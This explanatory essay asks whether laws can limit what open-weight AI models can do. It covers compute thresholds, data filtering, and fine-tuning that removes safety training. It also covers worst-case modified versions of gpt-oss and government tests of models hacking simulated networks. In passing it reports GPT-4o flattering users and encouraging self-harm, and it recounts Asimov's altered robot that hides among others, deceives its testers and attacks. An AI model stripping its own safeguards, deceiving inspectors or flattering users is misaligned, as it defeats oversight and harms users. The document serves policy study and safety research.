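# Whether legislatures can control the capabilities of widely released AI models

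## What a capability limit is and where a law can apply

A capability limit is a legal requirement that an artificial intelligence (AI) model be unable to do something. It differs from a ban on doing that thing. For example, a legislature worried about AI-designed poisons can make it a crime to design one, or it can require that models offered to the public be unable to help anyone design one.

People disagree about whether a capability limit can work for models that anyone may download, because a person who has downloaded a model can copy and change it, and its maker can no longer switch it off. Meanwhile, US state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects ranging from deepfakes to rogue AI systems (Curl and Rozenshtein, *Mapping AI Policy*, 2026).

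### Models, weights and copies

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function. Its developer trains it on data, mostly text or images, using computers to adjust billions of numbers inside it, called weights, until its outputs become useful. NTIA's *Glossary*, part of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, defines weights as "numerical parameters within an AI model" that help determine its output. Training is the expensive part, and leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. The finished model is a set of files, and anyone who has them can run it without the developer's help.

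A hosted model stays on the servers of its developer or a provider the developer has licensed, and people use it over the internet. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, run and change. Either can be widely released, meaning available to the general public. People often call open-weight models "open source", though most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code.

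According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), a developer that hosts its model can still monitor usage, cap the rate of requests, cut off a user, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model after release. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses all of these powers over that copy.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. A developer that finds a fault in an open-weight model can publish a corrected version and hope that people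 switch to it. Download sites can also delist the faulty version, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has stored a copy can keep using it or upload it elsewhere.

### Capability and safeguard

A model's capability is what a competent user can make it do, whether or not it does so by default. A safeguard is a measure that stops the model from using a capability it has.

A filter can block a request without changing what the model is able to do. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, asked DALL-E 2, OpenAI's hosted image generator, for a picture of Joe Biden in a funny hat and received a notice that the request might breach the content policy. DALL-E 2 could presumably draw a politician in a hat, but a filter stood between the user and the model. OpenAI also tried to reduce the model's ability to make violent and sexual images by removing such images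 from its training data, since a model that has seen few of them will be worse at making them.

Who can remove a safeguard depends on where the model runs. OpenAI's customers could not remove the DALL-E 2 filter because it ran on OpenAI's servers. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, came with a safety filter that users could disable by deleting a few lines of code. Developers can also train refusal into the weights, so there is no separate filter to delete. This is still a safeguard rather than a capability limit, because the knowledge needed to answer remains in the model and fine-tuning can bring it out. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of new examples, usually at a tiny fraction of the original training cost.

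At least one government has written the distinction into a legal text. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025, defined a category of models that could perform tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model belonged in the category even if its developer had added safeguards to block those tasks, or if it needed an easy modification to perform them.

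Toh and Jain also distinguish between how capable a system may become and who may obtain it. A rule that only vetted laboratories may use a certain hosted model restricts access but does not change the model's capabilities.

### Five points at which a law can apply

During training, a law can impose duties on the developer and on the firms that sell chips or rent out computing power. Anderljung and Hazell note that many of these firms probably already screen customers to comply with US trade restrictions. Inspectors can check quantity most easily, so laws use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the law applies. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most advanced and poses "systemic risk", according to the European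 Commission's *General FAQ*. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold. Officials can also ask for documents on the model's architecture, training data, testing and energy consumption.

Size is only a rough guide to capability, though. Executive Order 14110 used parameter counts (in effect, the number of weights) as well as computation, and covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters. NTIA's *Recommendations*, from the same 2024 report, notes that Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about 8 billion parameters, fell outside this definition but beat the older Llama 2 70B, which fell inside it, on a number of tests.

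A capability limit in the strict sense would also have to begin in training. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that downstream users cannot reactivate a capability that the model never learned, and they favour filtering hazardous material out of the training data. They work at Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open-weight models. An inspector could read the filtering rules and sample the data, but predicting the finished model's capabilities from the data is much harder. Casper and colleagues list the relation between training data and capabilities among the field's unsolved problems.

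At release, the law can still target the developer, and for an open-weight model this is the last moment when the developer holds the only copy. A legislature can forbid publication, require tests beforehand, or choose a milder rule, such as one NTIA describes that would let the public use a model on a host's servers but not download it. Inspectors at this stage examine the finished model. Ordinary testing, in which the tester types requests and reads the answers, establishes only the minimum that the model can do, so Tse and colleagues want developers to attack their own models by fine-tuning them before publication. Developers can also release a model in stages. Z.AI first gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners, then opened hosted access more widely, and published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete.

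Modification adds a new party, who may be a company, a university group or one person with a rented computer. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier takes on a developer's duties only by using more than one-third of the computation that went into the original model. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Removing safeguards takes far less. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for under $200. Even above the threshold, the modifier need only document the changes and the new training data, and an inspector has to know that the modifier exists before asking for the documents. Some hosts let customers fine-tune models on their servers, and those hosts can detect the fine-tuning and cut the customer off.

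Hosting and deployment involve businesses that regulators can locate. Some hosts, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, store weights for others to download. Others run models on their own machines and sell access, and deployers build models into products and services. An inspector can check whether a site still lists a model, whether a host's filters are on, what its logs contain and whether it knows who its customers are. Tse and colleagues call distribution platforms and deployers the main remaining points of control once weights are public, but concede that restrictions attached to an original model often disappear when someone uploads an altered version. Curl and Rozenshtein see deployers as one of the most promising targets, because harm is easiest to measure in a specific setting. A regulator can set a maximum error rate for a diagnostic tool and compare it with results from clinics, though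 this doesn't change the underlying weights.

The last point at which a law can apply is use. A statute or a licence can name forbidden uses in advance, and much of what people fear from AI, such as hacking, is already a crime. But enforcement can begin only after somebody has acted, and investigators then have to find out who it was. Curl and Rozenshtein describe anonymous accounts, traffic routed through foreign servers and encryption as obstacles. Private users can also fall outside a law's categories. The definition of a deployer in the EU AI Act's *Article 3*, for example, excludes people who use an AI system in a personal, non-professional activity. Licences are little easier to enforce. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, mention allegations that Chinese military users used them anyway.

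### What "control" can mean

Much of the disagreement about whether law can control AI comes from the word "control", which covers at least five different achievements.

The most demanding is prevention: nobody outside a permitted circle ever obtains a model with the capability.

A law may instead delay the capability's arrival. New capabilities usually appear first in the best closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) and later in open-weight ones. This interval is called the open-weight lag, and Casper and colleagues cite estimates of 6 to 12 months. NTIA calls it the "policymaking runway" and reasons that restrictions on open-weight models work best before it ends, because afterwards it may be impossible to remove the capability from circulation completely. Delay can help if defenders use the time, for example to fix software flaws that a new model can find.

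Control can also mean making a capability rarer or harder to acquire, as delisting does. A model's large size has the same effect without any law. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models need so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that the risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced groups. But they add that one such group can strip the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else.

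Punishing harmful use is a weaker sense again. It leaves the capability where it is and relies on deterrence.

The fifth sense is recall. Article 3 of the AI Act defines withdrawal as a measure that aims to stop a system still in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as one that aims to get a system back from those who already have it or to disable it in their hands. A company that hosts a model can do both in an afternoon. For an open-weight model, withdrawal means asking download sites to remove the files, and recall would mean removing or disabling the copies on every computer that holds them. Because the Act defines both measures by their aim, an order could legally count as a recall even if it retrieved nothing.

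A law can therefore delay the spread of a capability without preventing it. If a country forbids its developers to publish the weights of models above some level of hacking skill, and they all obey, a foreign developer may still publish a comparable model eight months later. According to NTIA, restrictions on distributing weights depend in significant part on agreement between countries. Anderljung and Hazell warn that restricting a capability may reduce legitimate use by more than it reduces misuse, and the refused picture of a hat is a small example.

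### The argument that law comes too late

The case against capability limits on downloadable models has a simple structure. Its advocates rarely set it out in full, but it needs four premises:

1. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies.
2. Nobody can find all the people who hold them.
3. Anyone who holds a copy can undo the limits built into it.
4. A law can limit what a model is able to do only by commanding some person who can be found and who has the power to comply.
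5. Therefore no law can limit what an open-weight model is able to do after its release.

The developer is easy to find but, by the first premise, has no power over the copies. The holders have that power, but by the second premise the state cannot find them all. The third premise rules out the remaining option, a limit that the developer builds in before release and that stays in place by itself. The conclusion applies only to open-weight models after release. It does not cover what a law can do during training or at the moment of publication, or hosted models, whose developers keep the weights. Some people also infer that the law should regulate only uses, which requires further argument.

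The premises need different kinds of evidence. The first, that a downloaded file has no link back to its maker, is technical and the least contested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)* relies on it when it calls the misuse of open-weight models a shared international interest. The second is practical and depends on how many people hold copies, how much hardware they need to run them, what records the download sites keep and whether foreign police cooperate, all of which can change.

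The third premise is technical again, and only experiments can settle it. Casper and colleagues accept a strong version of it, that enough fine-tuning with enough data will undo any model's safeguards. They conclude that protective techniques can at best make this onerous. Some limits may still take much more work to remove than others. The fourth premise is legal and rests on a view of how statutes operate. How well it holds in a given country depends on whom the legislature can command, at home and abroad, and on what the constitution allows it to forbid.

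## What tests show about limits built into downloadable models

The third premise, that anyone with a copy of a model can undo its built-in limits, is true of the most common kind of limit, trained refusals, which further training can remove. A law requiring open-weight models to refuse certain requests would therefore restrain only people who use the models unmodified.

Many researchers have also tried to make a finished model forget a subject by training it further. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reviewed tests of these methods and found that several hundred steps of additional training, or fewer, consistently undid them. (A step is one round of adjustments to the model's weights.) They suspect that the methods hide knowledge without erasing it, so they tried keeping the subject out of the model from the start.

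### Leaving a subject out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues work at EleutherAI (a research group that publishes open models), the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government body that tests AI models). They trained several models from scratch on text from which they had removed documents related to biological weapons. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). They also trained an otherwise identical model on the unfiltered text for comparison.

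The filter began with a list of technical terms. The stricter version discarded every document that contained two or more of them, about 8% of the main training text. In a milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents for the final phase of training and restored the harmless ones, which reduced the share of text removed in that phase from about 9% to 5%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

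The researchers measured what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology that is harmless in itself but closely related to dangerous biology. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models scored no better than chance on it. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model on common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology.

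O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. After 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, the models were still substantially resistant to relearning it. They withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best earlier methods.

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents might damage a limit by accident. In another test, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The models trained on filtered data still lacked the knowledge that had been filtered out. Circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a finished model's processing of a chosen subject, quickly stopped working. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on common, benign datasets can also wear away safety training more generally. A legislature that relied on limits added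 at the end of training would have to expect law-abiding businesses to remove some of them without noticing.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that filtering gives only modest protection in absolute terms. Their attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. It used roughly 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training, so a modifier who did the same would fall far below the European Commission's one-third threshold for modifiers. Anyone able to run 100 steps of such training could run thousands more for little extra money. Suitable training text may be scarcer than computing power. WMDP's questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, although they are fairly harmless, and hazardous material may be much harder to put together. O'Brien and colleagues do not know how much of it an attacker would need.

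The word "anyone" in the third premise is therefore too strong for this kind of limit, because a person with the weights would also need specialist data and the skill to use it. Defenders of the argument can replace it with "someone", since altered copies can spread. But it may take a while before someone makes such a copy, and that could be enough for a law meant only to cause delay.

### What filtering does not stop

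A model trained on data that excludes a subject can still use a passage about that subject included with a question. O'Brien and colleagues built a test of 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. A model connected to a search engine could find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a user with the same search engine could find them without the model, so the model would add little. That is only partly reassuring, because a strong model can also explain and combine what it finds. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped them from using the supplied passages, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text.

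The same weakness can be useful in a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train a model without the sensitive material, then connect it to a database of that material only for trusted users. The provider would control access to the capability, and anyone who stole the weights would not get the database with them.

Filtering also seems to work only on some kinds of capability. Two other research groups removed toxic text from training data and found that their models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works better on knowledge than on tendencies. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so a filter can catch most of those documents, but a model can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to go along with a harmful request, from almost any text. If they are right, a law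 could reasonably require that a model not know certain laboratory techniques, but filtering could not make a model unable to write hateful text.

The researchers also added false biology to the training data, hoping to make the missing knowledge harder to restore. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the test.

All of these results come from small, text-only models that were weak even for their size. A determined person might also find a better attack that succeeds where these failed.

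In August 2026, Casper and colleagues published a review with the same two first authors as *Deep Ignorance*. They conclude from later work that filtering can durably limit a model's knowledge of a whole scientific or engineering field, but not of niche topics within one. They do not know whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need much heavier filtering. It is also unclear whether a dangerous ability can emerge from documents that are each harmless. A developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long and expensive training run, and might then have to start again.

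The tests also don't show whether filtering can limit hacking. Finding a software flaw takes the same skill whether the goal is to repair it or exploit it, so a model that knew nothing about attacks would presumably be poor at defense too. This gap is awkward because hacking is the field in which government testers have followed the progress of open-weight models most closely.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

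In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with its weights. Before the release, OpenAI staff altered copies of the model to make them as capable as they could in biology and in hacking, then tested them. They never published these versions. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

On one biology test about the stages of creating a biological threat, the public version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score did not measure what it knew. An altered version scored above the human experts' baseline of roughly 20%.

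Overall, the altered model was less alarming than that result suggests. OpenAI compared it with o3, its strong hosted model at the time, which it had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level when it gives novices meaningful help creating known threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with web access. It was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

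The extra training raised scores on professional-level hacking challenges by less than the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. In simulated computer networks, every model, including o3, scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level in either field.

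OpenAI had also tried to limit gpt-oss's knowledge of biology by cutting several biology-related datasets to about half their size. Wallace and colleagues tested the effect by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. The two models did about equally well on biology, so the cut had made no substantial difference.

The two teams filtered differently, which may explain why this result appears to contradict *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues removed every document that their filter caught, while OpenAI halved some collections, and a model that reads half as many biology papers will probably still meet most of the facts. Casper and colleagues say that the effect of filtering may depend heavily on such details, and that developers often don't report how much they filtered, which makes precise comparison difficult.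 Both efforts might comply with a statute that only required developers to filter hazardous biology out of their training data, though only O'Brien and colleagues produced a model that lacked the knowledge. If the law is meant to limit a capability, an inspector has to test the finished model.

The OpenAI results warrant caution because the company was testing its own product, and the results contributed to its decision to release it. Its training data for hacking included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and most of its biology tests measured harmless stand-ins for dangerous skills. However, OpenAI did not give rival open-weight models the same treatment, so the comparison probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was.

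### Why the most skilled modifier sets the standard

OpenAI's model card states the principle behind the study, which is that anyone assessing an open-weight release should test the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. For a hosted model, it makes sense to test what users can get it to do despite its safeguards, but tests of an open-weight model need to measure how much a skilled person could get out of it after removing them, since everyone else can download the modified version.

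A developer's risk threshold is the point at which it must add protections or hold a model back. In their November 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues adjust this threshold for where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could absorb the harm. Unlike a hosted service, an open-weight release doesn't limit the first two. The same capability is therefore more likely to lead to misuse that nobody interrupts, so the developer should act at a lower level of capability. Because nobody can undo publication, too much caution is also easier to correct than too little.

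Testers must also decide how skilled a modifier to imagine. Wallace and colleagues assumed someone with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not train a comparable model from scratch. The upper limit is sensible, since a group that could build its own model would gain little from the release. Below that limit, the choice matters a good deal, because a tester who imagines a hobbyist will pass models that a criminal organisation could put to serious use.

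There is also a dispute about what to compare the result with. OpenAI emphasized marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to that of models people can already download. On most of its biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. This comparison is fair for a single release, since withholding a model that duplicates others protects nobody. But as Wallace and colleagues themselves point out, if each developer adds only a little to what the last one published, every release passes and the series can still reach a dangerous level. So a regulator would also need an absolute limit.

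Outside testers also need the right kind of access. In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, about a week before the weights' announced release date. A test at that stage can still influence a release, but testers who can use a model only through its developer's servers cannot modify it as freely as someone who later downloads the weights, so they may underestimate the worst case.

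### How soon a withheld capability appears elsewhere

A limit on one model, however durable, does little to keep a capability out of circulation if another developer publishes a model without the limit a few months later. In July 2026, AISI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI took a leading open-weight model, found the closed model that performed about equally well, and counted the months between their release dates.

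AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption, which ranged in difficulty from technically minded novice to expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second was a group of cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

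The strongest open-weight model in the study was GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026. On the short tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February. On The Last Ones it got about as far as Opus 4.5, from the previous November. AISI therefore estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025. Safeguards hardly hindered the testers.

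The estimate of 4 to 7 months has several weaknesses. AISI regards the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has fewer of them, and they lacked the active defenders that a well-protected company would have. The estimate also covers only the best open-weight model. DeepSeek's V4-Pro trailed by 5 months on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than a closed model that was already 7 months old and had not been among the best at hacking. AISI also made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be somewhat shorter for someone skilled at modifying them.

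Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has its own index of hacking skill. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry found that GLM-5.3 matched the level the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. Estimates of the lag in general capability are a little shorter. Epoch AI put the average since January 2026 at four months, up from three in an earlier estimate. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, which implies a lag of six months. All these estimates are well under a year, but they come from different tests, so comparing them shows little about whether the lag is growing.

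AISI warned in July 2026 that its figures could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made that spring. It got an answer from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI released in October and published the weights for in November. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June, five months before Kimi's weights, on three new ranges with stronger security, although neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Only 15 months before those weights were published, the worst-case version of gpt-oss had failed to get through OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. The ranges differ, so the comparison is loose, but OpenAI's reassuring result is plainly a poor guide to the open-weight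 models of late 2026.

Closed models have also improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these OpenAI models, tested with their safeguards switched off, broke into a better-defended network in every completed run. AISI had not planted a route for them to find. If open-weight models stay as far behind closed ones as they are now, someone will publish the weights of a model that can do this by about spring 2027.

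The lag sets a rough upper limit on what a legislature can gain by acting alone. The strongest open-weight models in these tests all come from Chinese companies, so an American or European ban on publishing weights would not have prevented their release. A country can still make use of the lag, because, as AISI notes, it gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to prepare.

### Falling costs and fixed compute thresholds

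The largest open-weight models are too expensive for many people to run, but only for a time. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

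That example is a 750-fold fall, much faster than the average, but the rate varies widely with what one measures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and others of 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold for two mathematics tests. AISI saw large differences in cost between models of similar skill. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro 28 cents, but GLM-5.2 was only about 60% cheaper than Opus 4.6.

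Hardware requirements fall too. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the most advanced models. This affects the second premise of the argument that law comes too late, which concerns finding the people who hold copies. A model that needs a rack of specialised chips will often run on rented machines, whose owner keeps records and is subject to regulation. Once an equally capable model runs on a home computer, there may be no company with records of who is using it.

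Progress of this kind also wears away compute thresholds. Suppose that a certain capability takes 10^26 FLOP of training today, and that training efficiency triples every year, so that each year the same result takes a third of the computation. The number of years until it takes only 10^25 FLOP is

log(10^26 / 10^25) / log 3 = log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1.

With Epoch AI's 13-fold rate in place of the tripling, the answer is log 10 / log 13 years, or about eleven months. This is probably too short, because the 13-fold rate is for the price of running a model, not the computation needed to train one. Prices also drop when chips get cheaper or hosts accept lower profits, and neither reduces the FLOP that training requires. Still, the two results give a sense of how quickly a number in a statute can go out of date.

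On the slower assumption, a developer that builds a model with this capability today uses ten times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but in a little over two years another developer can build an equally capable model with just under the threshold. The first developer would have to submit notifications and documents to the authorities and the second would not, even though the public would face the same capability from both.

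Legislators could lower the threshold every year to keep pace. If it started at 10^25 FLOP and fell by two-thirds annually, it would be about 1.4 × 10^22 after six years. The small models that O'Brien and colleagues trained took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, by the usual rule of thumb of six FLOP per weight per token. The law would then cover academic experiments, and regulators would have more developers to inspect, each of them harder to find.

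A legislature might instead want the threshold to cover only the few most advanced developers, as the European presumption does. It would then have to raise the threshold over time, since leading developers keep using more computation and others follow them past any fixed number. One threshold cannot serve both purposes for long, because raising it keeps the list of regulated companies short but leaves increasingly capable models below it.

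## Robot rules, from Asimov to the European Parliament

A compute threshold determines which developers a law covers, but the legislature still has to decide what their models must be unable to do. The best-known attempt to build such limits into machines comes from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who gave his fictional robots three laws. Chesterman (2025), in *Why, When, and How to Regulate AI*, mentions a 2007 report that South Korea had considered basing a Robot Ethics Charter on them.

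### What holds the three laws in place

In *Runaround* (Asimov, 1942), an engineer recites three laws for robots. A robot may not injure a person or, by doing nothing, let a person come to harm. It must obey human orders, unless an order conflicts with the First Law. It must protect itself, unless that conflicts with either of the first two laws.

The engineer and a colleague are stranded on Mercury and need selenium to repair the equipment that protects them from the sun. They send a robot called Speedy to fetch some, but corrosive gas near the selenium pool could destroy the robot. The order was casual, so the Second Law pulls Speedy forward only weakly, and the manufacturer has strengthened the Third Law in this model because it is so expensive. Speedy circles the pool at the distance where the two laws balance, until one of the men walks out into the deadly sunlight. The First Law outweighs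 the other two, so Speedy rescues him.

The laws therefore work more like settings that the manufacturer chooses for a robot's brain than like sentences that the robot reads. Chesterman points out that they were never law in the sense of a command that a state enforces. They constrained what robots could do rather than specifying what robots should do. Strictly speaking, they are safeguards and not capability limits, because a robot is strong enough to crush a person and the First Law only stops it from using that strength. But the difference hardly matters if nobody can remove the safeguard, and three features of Asimov's world make removal very hard.

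In Asimov's stories, one company, United States Robots and Mechanical Men, makes the robots. Their brains also depend on the laws. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993), a study of the stories as a thought experiment in engineering, quotes a passage in which a robot would stop working long before its First Law could fail. In later stories, designers would have to start almost from scratch to make a brain without the laws. Customers cannot alter the robots and do not own them. Clarke notes that the company only leases its robots, so it can withdraw old models after 25 years at most.

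Even so, governments in the stories don't rely on the laws alone. The engineers on Mercury also find some older robots, built when a ban on using robots on Earth looked likely. Their makers had tried to prevent the ban by making them more obedient and unable to walk without a human rider, but the engineers agree that this didn't help.

### "Little Lost Robot"

In a story from 1947, the company weakens the First Law itself. LitCharts' *I, Robot*, a study guide to the book that includes the story, describes a military research base in space where staff work near radiation that is harmless to people for short periods but destroys robots. The robots keep getting destroyed when they rush in to rescue the staff, so the base obtains some robots whose First Law forbids them to harm people but no longer requires them to prevent harm. The general in charge is desperate to keep this secret, and the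 company's own robot psychologist, Susan Calvin, learns of it only when something goes wrong.

Calvin sees that the remaining half of the law depends on the deleted half. An altered robot could drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing it was quick enough to catch the weight in time. Letting go would not yet have done any harm, and once the weight was falling, nothing would oblige the robot to catch it.

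An irritated technician then tells one of the altered robots to get lost, and it hides among 62 normal robots that look just like it. Calvin has a weight dropped towards a man, and all 63 robots jump up to save him, including the altered one, which is imitating the rest. In a second test, she tells them that electric cables will kill any robot that tries to save the man. None of them moves, because one robot has persuaded the others that a dead robot could save nobody. She finally exposes the altered robot with a trick that works because it knows more physics than the others, and it tries to attack her. She insists that the company's altered robots be destroyed, and the general agrees.

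The change had a sensible purpose and an important customer, and most exceptions to a built-in limit would probably begin the same way. Brookings' *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* makes the similar point that the military wants some real robots that can kill and that won't take orders from just anyone. The story also shows that an inspector may learn little by watching a machine behave well. The recall succeeded because every altered robot was at a base that nobody could leave, and the authorities knew how many to look for.

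Clarke concludes that ordinary law would have to back up the built-in laws. It would have to ban manufacturers from making robots without them, and robots that build other robots would have to pass them on. Someone would also have to audit the robots, which would be difficult because a designer could leave the First Law's wording alone and narrow the robot's definition of a human being. In another of Asimov's plots, one robot adds a chemical to a glass of milk, a second robot serves it, and the drinker dies, though neither robot has knowingly broken a law. A person could divide a harmful task between AI models in the same way, so a limit that works in each model separately might still fail.

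### The British principles

In September 2010, two British councils that fund research with public money invited specialists in technology, law, industry and the arts to discuss robots. The group wrote five rules and put them online in 2011. Boden, Bryson and colleagues formally published them with a commentary in *Principles of robotics* (2017).

They reject Asimov's laws partly because the laws wouldn't work. No robot could know all the ways in which a person might come to harm, for example. Their main objection is that the laws treat robots as if they were people, when the humans who design and use robots "must be the actual subjects of any law". Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, explains that the group intended its first three rules as corrections of Asimov's three:

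- Nobody should design a robot solely or primarily to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
- Humans, not robots, are the responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with existing law as far as is practicable.
- Robots are products, and their designers should use processes that assure their safety and security.

Under the other two rules, robots should not deceive vulnerable users about being machines, and it should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

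None of the five rules limits what a robot can do. The rule on weapons concerns what a robot is designed for, and Boden and colleagues accept that a creative user could probably find a violent use for any robot. A developer that trained an AI model for general use would comply with an equivalent rule, however much the model could help a poisoner.

The rules have no legal force of their own. Boden and colleagues describe them as "not intended as hard-and-fast laws", and Bryson wanted them to become law but had not found a way to make that happen. The rules did become part of British Standard BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots. Bryson thought existing law should be enough for ordinary commercial robots, with manufacturers as responsible for them as for cars or power tools.

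The group did consider what happens when a user modifies a robot. The designer and the user might then share the blame, and an injured person could use a public register, like the one for cars, to find out whom to approach first. Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, objects that responsibility is harder to trace than the rules suggest, because people work within overlapping systems that they may only partly understand. Bryson compares a robot that crashes into a house to a car, whose owner can be found from its number plate. A register would be harder to use for AI models, because a hacked network may contain nothing to show which copy of a model the attacker used.

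The group came closest to the problem of open-weight models when it discussed open-source software for robots. Its members strongly favoured open source, but they worried about giving robots to "script kiddies", unskilled hackers who use other people's tools. They said they needed help thinking about this and proposed no rule.

### The European Parliament's resolution

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament voted on its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). The text quotes Asimov's laws in a footnote and states that they "must be regarded as being directed at the designers, producers and operators of robots" because they "cannot be converted into machine code". An earlier draft by the European Parliament (2017) had applied this reading only until robots became self-aware, if they ever did. The final version dropped that condition and added that the reading covers robots with built-in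 autonomy and the ability to learn.

The vote was 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the official summary of the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*. Parliament was using its right to ask the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose a directive, so the vote itself did not create any law. EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) explained that the Commission could refuse if it gave reasons.

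The request for kill switches is even weaker. It appears in an annex, in a model "licence" under which designers "should integrate obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" consistent with reasonable design objectives. Under a matching licence, users may not modify any robot so that it can function as a weapon. Parliament offered these licences as part of a charter for the Commission to take into account, alongside a code of conduct that it expressly called voluntary, so the resolution did not require anyone to fit a kill switch.

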